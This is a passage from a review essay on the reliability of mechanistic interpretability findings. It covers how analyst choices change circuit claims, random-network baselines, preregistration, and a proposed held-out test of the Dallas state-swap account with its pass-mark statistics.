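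The threshold rule rejected 52% of specifications, including 78% of those that used sufficiency as the performance measure but only 13 of the 3,960 that used comprehensiveness. As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the remaining specifications instead of the intended 25%. The performance measure affects the claim more than any other choice, so a more even mix could have given a noticeably different F.

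The study also has a single author and covers only one model and one task. Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance and has planned a smaller replication on Pythia-160m, another small model. Miller and colleagues had already made the basic point in 2024, when they showed that circuit scores depend heavily on small decisions about how to remove edges. Mahale used their library and added the other choices.

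### A rule for accepting a claim

Mahale proposes a simple criterion for deciding whether a claim is stable enough to file with a regulator. The company declares the defensible options, publishes the program that turns circuits into claims, and calculates π*, the share of specifications that give the most common claim. The claim is acceptable at tolerance α if

π* ≥ 1 − α

At the loosest tolerance Mahale considered, 20%, at least 80% of specifications would have to agree. In the main analysis, 41% did. Even for a much vaguer claim with two possible values, agreement reached only 73%.

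This rule spares the regulator from deciding which options are correct. But a company could leave out options that give awkward results, and someone would have to notice the omission. It could also make the claim vaguer until nearly every circuit fits it. Random circuits with 1,000 edges would pass at any tolerance, because they all produce the same claim. The criterion can show that a claim depends too much on the analyst's choices, but passing it is little evidence that the claim is true.

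### More than one valid explanation

If different choices lead to different circuits, there may be no single correct circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR.

The researchers removed parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 smaller circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit by assigning every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activity. Each circuit had about 536 such interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total.

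They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two different algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that matched each one. This test was stricter because it required changing a step in the algorithm to have the same effect as changing the corresponding neurons. Both algorithms passed, with 159 perfect matches in total. So even a perfect score on an intervention test doesn't guarantee a unique explanation.

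The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. A language model does many tasks with the same parts, so it might have fewer valid explanations per part than these toy results suggest. Méloux and colleagues also accept that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation makes good predictions.

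Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence from a real language model in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They searched GPT-2 for a circuit that identifies the indirect object, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each gets every example right when the researchers switch off all other edges. Yet the circuits share only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. They are about the same size, so a difference in size can't explain the low overlap.

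This doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-2 contains two independent mechanisms. When the researchers switched off just the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, even though this removed only 96 of the second circuit's edges. Either those shared edges are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off. An optimiser that can choose among thousands of edges may also find a combination that does the task in a way the full model doesn't.

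### Variation from one set of prompts to another

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like an average in a survey. They measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 on many indirect-object prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. With the faster approximation that most researchers use, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

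They then resampled the dataset 100 times, with some prompts appearing more than once and others not at all, and searched for a circuit each time. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap between these circuits was 0.56. It was higher when they generated new prompts (0.79) or paraphrased the old ones (0.80).

Changing the method could have a larger effect. On a task where Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has to complete a year with a later one, one set of options gave a circuit whose overlap with the most typical circuit was 0.09. The two circuits were about equally accurate, giving a different answer from the full model on 20% and 19% of examples. On the indirect-object task, the circuits gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of examples, so their disagreement with each other may only show that none of them explains much.

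These results are compatible with Mahale's finding that the sampled prompts hardly affect the claim, because many edges can change while the circuit stays mostly in the late layers. An attribution graph describes one prompt, so it has no sampling error of this kind. The error does arise when an analyst generalizes from a few graphs to how the model answers questions about capitals.

### Could different circuits implement one mechanism?

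*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) argues that differences between circuits can be superficial. The study used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", then some unrelated words, then "A B C", and has to predict "D". The researchers extracted 75 circuits, three for each of five word groups (four frequency bands and a mixed control) in each of five Pythia models.

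The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but a circuit extracted from either kind also worked on the other. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most frequency bands' circuits were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activity between frequency bands also worked, as it should if the model processes them the same way.

The likely explanation is that many edges are redundant. The search algorithm removes edges one at a time, and small differences in the data can determine which of two interchangeable edges it removes first. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues also trained small models to follow two different rules. The tests correctly found different mechanisms in those models.

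Mahale responds that the circuits in the GPT-2 study don't behave alike. On average, two circuits are both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, but Cohen's kappa is only 0.015, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The circuits succeed about equally often, but knowing which examples one gets right is almost no help in predicting which ones another gets right.

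This is good evidence that the circuits aren't interchangeable, but weaker evidence that they represent different mechanisms. The smallest circuits are right only 51% of the time on a two-option task, and circuits that are practically guessing will have a kappa near zero whatever the model does. Makou and colleagues' method keeps 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy in all but the smaller models, so the two studies aren't comparing circuits of similar quality.

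Mahale's larger circuits are more accurate, reaching 95%, but kappa is still below 0.05. At that accuracy the circuits agree on 92% of examples, and the low kappa mostly reflects which few examples each one gets wrong. Two imperfect copies of the same mechanism could easily make different mistakes. Applying Makou and colleagues' tests to accurate circuits of similar size from different methods would be more decisive.

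Some variation in conclusions may also reflect real differences within the model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may use different mechanisms for examples with the same task label, which the usual methods merge into one circuit. A model might recall some state capitals in two steps and others from memory. Averaging results over analysis choices would then hide this difference.

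Makou and colleagues didn't test circuits made of features, and describe the question as open. *CircuitSteer* (2026) offers limited evidence from Gemma-2-2B. When the researchers drew new examples, the feature circuits overlapped by 0.58 to 0.77, but the steering directions calculated from them hardly changed (cosine similarity 0.90 to 0.97). *CircuitSteer* describes this as expected, because averaging over many features hides changes in individual edges. The steering result is therefore robust to new examples, but an account that depends on a particular edge might not be.

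### Explanations of random networks

Agreement between analysts is reassuring only if their method wouldn't produce an equally good explanation when there is nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people, and found "activity" related to the people's emotions. They had intentionally left out a correction for testing thousands of locations at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, and cites work in which several methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

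They propose repeating the whole analysis on B randomised copies of the network. If k of these score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 20 random copies, none of which matches the real network, this gives 1/21, or about 0.048.

One study tested probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of a text from a model's internal activity. Probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer of the language model BERT, but not significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than their random counterparts only in the middle layers. Random networks preserve a lot of information about their input, so a probe can succeed even if the model has learned nothing relevant.

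For a similar test of circuit tracing, researchers would train a transcoder on a randomised model, build graphs for both that model and the original, and ask an annotator to label the graphs without knowing which model each came from. If the annotator found a "Texas" step equally often in both, the step would be poor evidence of reasoning. The randomised model wouldn't answer "Austin", so researchers would have to trace the "Austin" output anyway or randomise only some layers.

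Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network "a very low bar", and the Dallas swaps would surely clear it, since there is no reason to expect a random network to output Sacramento when someone adds features from a prompt about Oakland. Comparison with a random network would be more useful for accounts that depend mainly on labels and a readable diagram.

### What a multiverse of attribution graphs would look like

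Mahale's design can be reused for attribution graphs, especially the fixed rule for turning a graph into a claim and the separate results for each graph size. The numbers don't apply to them, though. An attribution graph for one prompt removes the choices of which prompts to sample and how to alter them, but adds choices about the dictionary, labels and supernodes, so it isn't clear whether the flip rate would be higher or lower.

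Researchers have already measured parts of the grid. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, pruned each of 50 graphs from Gemma-2-2B and 20 from Llama-3.2-1B under nine combinations of node and edge thresholds. The average overlap between the resulting graphs was 0.33 for Gemma and 0.35 for Llama. These figures are low partly because Parekh combined strict node thresholds with loose edge thresholds and vice versa, so that no graph would simply be a smaller version of another.

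Parekh then kept only the edges that survived every combination. On 20 prompts, transplanting the core nodes' activity from another prompt moved the output towards that prompt's answer by 19.4, compared with 6.8 for random nodes and 1.6 for nodes with similar influence. This suggests the core matters to the model. But in an earlier check with three threshold settings, the correlation between how often an edge survived and its estimated effect was only 0.29, so stability isn't a reliable measure of importance. Parekh also doesn't report whether a person would have drawn different conclusions from the different graphs.

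The dictionary is likely to affect the conclusions too. Several studies of how dictionaries vary use sparse autoencoders, which are similar to transcoders but reproduce the model's activity at one point instead of what a layer does. When researchers retrain an autoencoder from a different random start, some features don't reappear. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 92% of features in a 512-feature dictionary had a match after retraining, but only 55% did in a 32,768-feature dictionary.

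Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found one reason why the choice of dictionary affects graphs. Many autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features, such as 16 out of 32,768, and set the rest to zero. When Li transferred a graph from one dictionary to another, much of it was lost, and the missing part involved features just below the cut-off. A feature may therefore exist in both dictionaries but appear in only one graph.

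Li's results also show that the choice of measure can decide which graph looks better. When a feature was removed, a graph that recalculates which features make the cut-off predicted the effect on other features with a median error of 0.12, against 0.74 for a standard graph. But in a test of subject–verb agreement, it was worse than the standard graph at predicting the effect on the model's output.

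For grouping and intervention, the closest evidence comes from experiments on neurons. Goodfire showed that removing 18 neurons changed a model's answer to a *Lion King* riddle from "Scar" to "Simba", an intermediate step in the riddle. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) ran similar tests on three smaller models. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons, set their activity to what it is on a question about the intermediate step, and then did the same for each of the 4,096 subsets of those neurons.

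The full group was rarely necessary. In 17 of the 28 cases where it made the model favour the intermediate answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do the same. An analyst could have published either subset as the group behind the answer, and both would have passed the test. The *Lion King* riddle wasn't one of these cases in at least two of the models, where no subset of fewer than seven neurons was enough. Such pairs were most common when the model was unsure of its original answer, although Yavuz noticed that pattern only after looking at the data.

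In another experiment, the conclusion depended on which values replaced the neurons' activity. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. But giving the 12 neurons their values from questions about other capitals had almost no effect. Their activity was nearly the same for every question, so they probably helped the model answer in general without representing any particular capital. An analyst who only suppresses a feature group could similarly mistake a general role for a specific one.

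A grid for the Dallas prompt could look like this:

| Choice | Possible options |
|---|---|
| Dictionary | Cross-layer; per-layer; per-layer from another random start |
| Node threshold | 0.7; 0.8; 0.9; 0.95 |
| Annotator | A person who hasn't seen the edges; a language model; the fixed rules from *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* |
| Grouping rule for ambiguous features | By meaning; by the word on which they are active; in their own box |
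| Last layer of the intervention | Three fixed distances from the feature's own layer |
| Strength | −1×; −2×; −5× |

The first four choices give 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 108 accounts. The last two, layer and strength, give nine versions of each intervention, or 972 tests in total. It makes sense to report the two groups of choices separately, because layer and strength affect whether an account passes but not what it claims.

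A simple program could then compare the arrows into "say Austin" and classify each account as, for example, "mostly through the state", "mostly direct", "about equal" or "no state step". The researcher would need to define "about equal" before running the analysis. The results should also show how the claims vary with the number of nodes, because in GPT-2 most of the disagreement came from mixing tiny and enormous graphs.

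If the conclusion were "mostly through the state" in 100 of the 108 accounts, readers would have little reason to worry about which threshold or annotator the analyst had picked. They could still doubt the account, because all 108 graphs would share some assumptions, including fixed attention patterns. If those patterns hide the step that determines the answer, every account in the grid will omit it.

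## Writing the predictions down before the test

A researcher can commit to one version of an analysis instead of running every defensible one. Preregistration does this by recording the hypotheses, analysis choices and decision rules, with a date, before the test is run. An analyst who has already written down the intervention's features, layer and strength, along with the predicted answer, can't search for a combination that works.

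No one seems to have published a preregistered test of an account that came from an attribution graph. Some interpretability researchers have preregistered related work, though, and others have proposed rules for disclosure and review. The proposals differ most in how much a researcher has to decide before seeing the results.

### Numerical bars

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, studied a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters that reads strings of brackets and tracks how deeply they are nested. Before the analysis, McCann set four bars that a description of the model's mechanism had to clear:

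| What the bar compares | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model's outputs and those of the algorithm it supposedly follows | KL divergence below 0.0001 | 0.000174 |
| The weights of the model and of the description | Largest mean squared error below 0.001 | 0 |
| Predicted and measured effects of patching one component | Correlation above 0.99 | 0.9996 |
| Predicted and measured effects of removing one component | Correlation above 0.99 | 0.9997 |

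The description missed the first threshold by a factor of 1.74. McCann reports this as a near miss and attributes it mostly to nesting depth, where the model spreads some probability over neighbouring depths. Without the threshold, a researcher could easily have called the match excellent and stopped investigating.

The other three results look better but are much weaker evidence, because the description could hardly have failed those tests. McCann built it from the model's own weights, so the weights matched automatically. The method for predicting the effect of a change is mathematically equivalent to measuring it, apart from a small approximation error, so the correlations had to be close to 1. McCann acknowledges this and treats the three results as checks that the software works.

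The original plan predicted effects from gradients instead. On five trained copies of the model, that method's correlations ranged from −0.63 to 0.59. McCann had a good technical reason to replace it, but the threshold stayed at 0.99, and the new method turned a demanding test into an uninformative one. A preregistered threshold means little unless the researcher also fixes the prediction method and checks that a wrong account could fail to meet the threshold. McCann did run this kind of check for the first two thresholds, by blurring the model's depth outputs. The damaged model scored nearly a thousand times worse on the first and failed the second.

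The correlations became informative when McCann used one copy of the model to predict the effects in four others, where they fell to between 0.52 and 0.69. McCann's explanation is that the copies do the same computation in differently rotated coordinates. This left open the possibility that a more thorough search for the right rotation would also make the weights match, but the weight error was still about 0.28 at best, or 280 times the threshold, and no setting met the threshold for any pair of copies. If the standard had been "broadly similar weights", someone could still have defended the conjecture.

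### A plan with two abstracts

Mahale fixed much more in advance for the multiverse study. The plan covered every option in the grid, the program that turns circuits into claims, the rules for excluding circuits, and the result that would confirm or reject each hypothesis. Mahale tagged it in a public repository before the main run and wrote two abstracts, one for each possible direction of the result. Mahale recorded any later deviation in a dated log, noting whether the decision came before or after seeing the affected result.

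McCann's paper shows why one complete log is useful. It describes a change to the training penalty as the project's only deviation from the original plan, but elsewhere it reports replacing the prediction method and the planned way of writing the description, and testing on 10 million samples instead of 100 million. McCann discloses all of these changes, but readers have to compile the list themselves.

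A registered measure can also turn out to be a poor one, as happened with Mahale's plan. Mahale predicted that the claims would disagree more often than the circuits' answers did, by more than 0.10. The prediction held overall but failed at 6 of the 10 circuit sizes. Mahale reports the registered result alongside the breakdown by size, which seems right, because the overall result alone would mislead readers and dropping it would defeat the purpose of the plan.

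### Disclosure and continuous review

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want interpretability papers to follow a norm from econometrics. A paper that makes a causal claim would say so in its abstract, name the strategy that supports the claim, list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion changes if the assumptions fail. They argue that an intervention can change the output without showing that the proposed mechanism caused the change. For the Dallas account, one assumption might be that suppressing "Texas" doesn't activate another route to the answer.

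In an audit of ten papers, Lin and Liu found none with a section on such assumptions, although six discussed some of them. They also report finding no such section in a larger audit of 30 papers, but the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they would have missed one in the body of a paper.

This norm would make accounts easier to criticise, because readers would know which assumptions to attack. But it doesn't require predictions in advance, so an author could write the list after the experiment and include only the assumptions the experiment supported. The norm also applies only to causal claims, so an author could avoid it by saying that "Texas" features are associated with the answer.

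*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on what happens after publication. It starts from two peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right but hard to compare because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues propose a platform where researchers post replications, negative results and criticisms of published claims, and the community gradually turns good practice into guidelines.

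They also want software that tracks what each claim depends on. If someone showed that an assumption behind the Dallas account was false, the system would mark the account as doubtful and alert people who follow it. It could also record whether a hypothesis came before or after the results. This would be valuable because failed replications are easy to miss in forum comments and chat servers. But the platform has no users yet, and it would only record whether researchers had preregistered a hypothesis, not require them to.

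### The closest existing test

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) is the nearest thing to a preregistered test of a circuit-tracing claim. It tested whether four small open models, with 0.6 billion to 2.6 billion parameters, plan rhymes in poems at the newline, as Haiku seems to. For the main experiment, Jacopin stopped each poem at a newline, added a feature for a new rhyme word there, and had the model write the next line. Jacopin registered the criteria for success before the runs.

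The prediction failed with all four combinations of model and transcoder. In the most favourable case, 38 of 720 lines ended in the new rhyme group, compared with 21 of 720 without the intervention. The added feature had a strong effect, but mostly on the next word. In the same case, the injected word opened 703 of 720 lines when Jacopin also suppressed the original rhyme.

These runs show several practical problems with fixing a test in advance:

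- The registered measure had a flaw. A line that began with the injected word "around" and also ended with it counted as a success. Jacopin recounted without lines that contained the injected word, and the successes in that case disappeared. The paper labels the recount as exploratory and still reports the registered figure.
- A control had an unsuitable threshold. Jacopin had registered that random features should raise the target word's probability by less than ten times. Many random features broke this limit for common words, but only because the starting probabilities were tiny. Jacopin discloses the change to absolute probabilities, which stayed below 0.007%.
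- An earlier version was too small. With one prompt and 20 lines per condition, it couldn't distinguish a success rate near zero from one just under 40%. The larger version could detect rates of about 1% to 6%, depending on the model and transcoder.

Jacopin had no tool for building attribution graphs with these transcoders on a consumer graphics card, and instead searched for features that promote rhyming words. At the position where steering worked, these features were inactive before the intervention, so the experiments couldn't test the effect of suppressing an active planned word. Jacopin also replaced all of Gemma-2-2B's activity at the newline, without using a transcoder, and the rhyme changed in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. This is good evidence against newline planning in that model, but it doesn't test an account drawn from an attribution graph.

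### A protocol for the Dallas account

The Dallas account is a good candidate for such a test because it makes a specific prediction. If the analyst replaces one state's features with another's, the model should name the other state's capital.

The test needs swaps whose results nobody knows. Birardi and Paulo have already published results for all 2,450 swaps between US states in Gemma-2-2B, so a researcher can't hold out a pair there. One of the Qwen-3 models would be a better choice for researchers outside Anthropic, since per-layer transcoders for them are public. Anthropic could run the same test on Haiku.

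A workable protocol would be:

1. Write down the claim and its scope. For example: "On prompts of the form 'Fact: the capital of the state containing [city] is', the model activates features for the state, and these features largely determine which capital it names."
2. Check which capitals the model gets right without any intervention. Set aside ten states for exploration, starting with those it gets wrong. Texas and California belong here because their results are so well known. So does Oklahoma, because adding features for the state might directly produce the first word of "Oklahoma City". If more than ten states have problems like these, use fewer swaps and recalculate the pass mark.
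3. Explore freely on those ten states. Try different transcoders, thresholds, layers and strengths, and keep notes on what works.
4. Freeze the transcoder, the pruning thresholds, the range of layers, one strength for suppressing features and one for adding them. Let the attention patterns respond during the intervention, as Birardi and Paulo did, so that the procedure doesn't block effects that work through attention.
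5. Build graphs for the other 40 states without running any interventions. Give the features to two annotators who don't know the hypothesis. They see texts that activate each feature, mixed with features from unrelated graphs, but they don't see the prompts or the edges. A feature joins a state's group only if both annotators say it represents that state. A feature for one city doesn't count.
6. Deposit the plan, code, labels and list of swaps with an independent service that records the date.
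7. Arrange the 40 states in a random circle. On each state's prompt, suppress its features and add those of the next state. Every state is then the source once and the target once, which gives 40 swaps.
8. Repeat each swap with random features from the same pruned graphs, matching the number of features in each layer and leaving out the groups for the state, the city and the answer.
9. Count a swap as a success only if the model's most likely completion is the full name of the predicted capital.

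The last rule is stricter than the one Birardi and Paulo used. They counted a success if the continuation contained the first token of the capital's name, which may be only part of a word.

#### Setting the pass mark

Suppose the rule is that at least 28 of the 40 swaps must produce the predicted capital. If an account is right half the time, and the swaps are independent, its chance of passing is

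P(X ≥ 28) = Σ C(40, k) × 0.5⁴⁰ ≈ 0.008

where the sum runs over k from 28 to 40, and C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose which k swaps succeed. So it would pass about 0.8% of the time. The researcher should also check that a good account would probably pass:

| Chance that each swap succeeds | Chance of at least 28 successes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 60% | 13% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 80% | 96% |

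The rule is therefore good for distinguishing accounts that work half the time from those that work 80% of the time. It isn't a fair test of an account that is only expected to work 70% of the time, because such an account would fail almost as often as it passed.

The swaps aren't perfectly independent, since each state appears in two of them. Using each state only once as the target should help, because a few difficult targets could determine the result if they appeared many times. Birardi and Paulo found that most states worked as sources but that a few, such as Nevada and Vermont, hardly ever worked as targets.

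Their figures also show how much the freeze matters. By searching over settings, they reached a 72.8% success rate, which would be about 29 successes out of 40, just enough to pass. With one fixed setting they got 31.4%, which would be about 13 successes and a clear failure. Their default setting was probably far from the best one, because most successful swaps used much lower strengths and often only some of the groups. A researcher could look for a better setting during exploration, but would then have to use it on every held-out swap.

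Thirteen successes in 40 would still be far more than random features would probably achieve. In Birardi and Paulo's state swaps, random features succeeded only 0.7% of the time even with a search over settings, or less than one success in 40. A result of 13 would suggest that the labels contain useful information but that the features don't reliably determine the answer. The researcher should report the number of successes as well as whether the account passed.

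#### Testing ordinary use

Even if the swaps succeed, the model might normally rely on a shortcut, so the protocol needs a second prediction. On each of the 40 original prompts, zeroing the state's features should reduce the probability of the correct capital more than zeroing one matched random group of features does.

Here the 50% figure is what chance would produce if the state features mattered no more than the random ones. Each comparison would then be like a coin toss, and the same pass mark of 28 would give a false pass about 0.8% of the time. The control is essential because in three of Birardi and Paulo's four domains, random features suppressed the original answer *more* than the labelled ones did.

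### Results that would count against the account

The researcher should list these results in the plan:

- Fewer than 28 swaps produce the predicted capital.
- Random features produce the predicted capital in more than 6 of the 40 swaps.
- Zeroing the state's features does more damage than zeroing the random group on fewer than 28 prompts.
- The annotators find no features for the state in more than 4 of the 40 graphs.

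If the swaps pass but the zeroing test fails, the researcher could still reasonably say that the model can use state features to choose a capital, but not that the route through the state is the main explanation for the original answers.

The plan should also deal with likely excuses:

| Excuse | Rule set beforehand |
|---|---|
| The strength was too low or too high | No changes after the freeze; another strength needs a new test on new cases |
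| The output was nonsense | It counts as a failure, because exploration was the time to find a workable strength |
| The transcoder had no feature for that state | It counts as a failed swap, because the account says that the graph shows this step |
| The model didn't know the capital | The researcher checked this before choosing the 40 states |
| Error nodes carried too much influence | Exclude graphs above a stated limit before any intervention, whether or not they seem likely to succeed |
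| The labels were wrong | New labels are a new hypothesis, and these 40 swaps can't confirm it |

Some runs will fail for reasons unrelated to the account, such as a software bug. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules a model retains during pretraining, handles this by classifying registered predictions as passed, failed or unscoreable. A prediction is unscoreable only if it fails a validity check written in advance, and the study never reclassifies it as a pass or a failure.

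One such check for the Dallas test would be to replace a prompt's activity with its own, which should change nothing. Jacopin used this check in all 42 patching runs. In a related check, Jacopin patched a position where the two poems had identical activity. An early version failed this check, which exposed a defect in the code.

Even a clear pass would not show that the model itself divides its activity into the features used in the test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) treats the Dallas intervention as the best available standard for a mechanistic explanation, but points out that the features being changed still belong to the transcoder. The model's response shows only that changing its activity in those directions affects the answer.

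### Are case studies enough?

Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "existence proofs", which show that a particular mechanism operates in a particular context but don't measure how often Haiku uses it. They think qualitative discoveries are ultimately the best way to judge an interpretability method, just as people judge a microscope by what it lets scientists find. They also argue that their field still lacks the right concepts and needs the kind of descriptive work that came before major advances in biology.

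If the claim is that Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme, one poem is enough to support it, and it doesn't matter that the researchers picked a clear one. But the account of that poem still has to be right, and selection can make a wrong account look right. If researchers tested 100 wrong accounts, and each had a 5% chance of passing, about five would pass and look like existence proofs. The Dallas swaps are fairly safe from this problem because their predictions were so specific.

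Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make the philosophical case for a stricter standard in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are about the model itself, refer to real things inside it, describe a causal mechanism step by step, and are falsifiable. On this definition, an account of features that no result could contradict does not count as a mechanistic explanation.

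In practice, this conflicts with Lindsey and colleagues less than it might seem to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require testable predictions, but they don't require anyone to record them before the test. The Dallas account makes testable predictions, so it meets their condition. *Case Study*, a web page that applies a validity checklist to the best-known GPT-2 circuit, similarly gives that circuit an "implicit pass" on falsifiability, because its predictions were concrete enough to fail even though the researchers hadn't preregistered them.

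That seems fair as a judgement about the claim, but whether the claim has survived a severe test depends on how the researchers chose the prediction and the settings. Preregistration adds most when the prediction is loose, such as "the group becomes less active", and least when it names a single unlikely answer.

#### Weighing falsifiability against other virtues

The companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) treats falsifiability as a minimum requirement and then compares explanations on other qualities. It considers the most important to be simplicity, being hard to vary, and fruitfulness, which is success on data that wasn't available when the explanation was formed. It rates current circuit methods poorly on fruitfulness, which the held-out swaps would measure.

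An explanation is hard to vary if small changes make it worse. They score an explanation E as

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability of the observed data if E is true and k(E) is the complexity of E. The explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises this score.

This score can be used to judge an exception added after a failed prediction. Suppose the Dallas account gives each swap a 90% chance of success, and the swap to Nevada fails. Someone then adds "except for Nevada", which raises the probability the account gives this failure from 10% to 90%. The fit improves by log₂(0.9/0.1), or about 3.2 bits. But specifying one state out of 50 takes log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, so the score falls and the exception isn't worth adding.

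An excuse that covers several failures can improve the fit by more bits than it takes to state. Birardi and Paulo name five states that hardly ever worked as targets and suggest that the model gives their capitals a low probability to begin with. If this rule explained all five failures, it would improve the fit by about 16 bits, and it could probably be stated in fewer. It would also be easy to test on countries.

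The calculation depends on how complexity is measured, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that interpretability researchers haven't settled on a measure. Someone who wanted to keep an excuse could choose a measure under which it adds little complexity. The score is therefore more useful for thinking about excuses than as a decision rule.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are also less enthusiastic about description for its own sake. They compare cataloguing a model's features to naming every beetle species in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact, and argue that the field must eventually find general principles. Lindsey and colleagues could reply that their case studies already describe how features interact, and that finding general principles requires examples.

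Both sides could accept that the standard should depend on how an account will be used. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that rough explanations may be enough for steering or monitoring a model, while guarantees about a safety-critical system need more precise ones. A case study is enough to show that a mechanism is worth investigating. But if a company wants to cite the mechanism as evidence that its model is safe, it seems reasonable to ask for a preregistered test on new cases.

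### Cost, timing and gaming

The Dallas protocol would need only modest computing time, which partly answers the objection that preregistration takes too much work. Birardi and Paulo needed 14 to 24 minutes on a single mid-range AI chip to build, label and group the graph for one state, so 50 states would take 12 to 20 hours, plus the time for the swaps. Human labelling would take more effort, since two people would have to go through 40 graphs, though they wouldn't need to trace any paths. A language model could do the labelling if nobody showed it the prompts. Preregistering every interesting graph would still be wasteful, so researchers should save it for claims that other people are likely to rely on.

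The objection that preregistration is premature is stronger. McCann's planned prediction method didn't work on a trained model, and Jacopin's limit for random features was unsuitable for common words. Both had fixed part of a test before they understood the tools well enough. Researchers who explore can also find things they would miss by following a plan. Someone who set out only to confirm that Haiku improvises its rhymes might never have looked at the newline.

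These are reasons to explore first and to try out the measurements on cases that won't count, but not to skip the later test. Lan and colleagues give a similar answer to the worry that standards would discourage creative work. They want guidelines to be minimal and open to revision, and they warn against treating a completed checklist as proof of quality. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), which studies how researchers evaluate automatic explanations, shows that exploration and planned tests can appear in one paper. It preregistered two sets of follow-up experiments, added the outcomes without editing the rules, and listed the unplanned analyses.

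Preregistration is also easy to game, because a researcher could run the experiment privately and then write a "prediction" that matches the result. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) gives the exact second its plan was frozen, along with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Its analysis also stops if any of the registered scripts has changed. But the repository is private and has no independent timestamp, as the paper acknowledges. A reader can use the hash to check that a copy of the plan is unaltered, but can't confirm that the plan existed before the results.

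Depositing the plan with an independent service records its date, but doesn't show whether someone secretly ran the test beforehand. Separating the people who make the predictions from those who run the test would help more. For Haiku, outside researchers could choose the states and write the predictions, and Anthropic could run the interventions and publish every result.

Someone could also register a test that is almost impossible to fail. Three of McCann's four bars turned out to be that easy to pass on the original model. Readers therefore need to know how often a wrong account would pass. Researchers can estimate this in the plan with a calculation like the one for 28 out of 40, or by running the test on a deliberately wrong account.

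Finally, a team could register many tests and publish only the ones that pass. If it tried 20 accounts that were each right half the time, the chance that at least one would get 28 swaps out of 40 is

1 − (1 − 0.0083)²⁰ ≈ 0.15

A public list of every registered test would let readers see the other 19. *Natural Ungrokking* does this within a single paper, listing all its registered predictions, including the failures. It had named seven results in advance that would be strong evidence against its claims, and it reports that two of them occurred.
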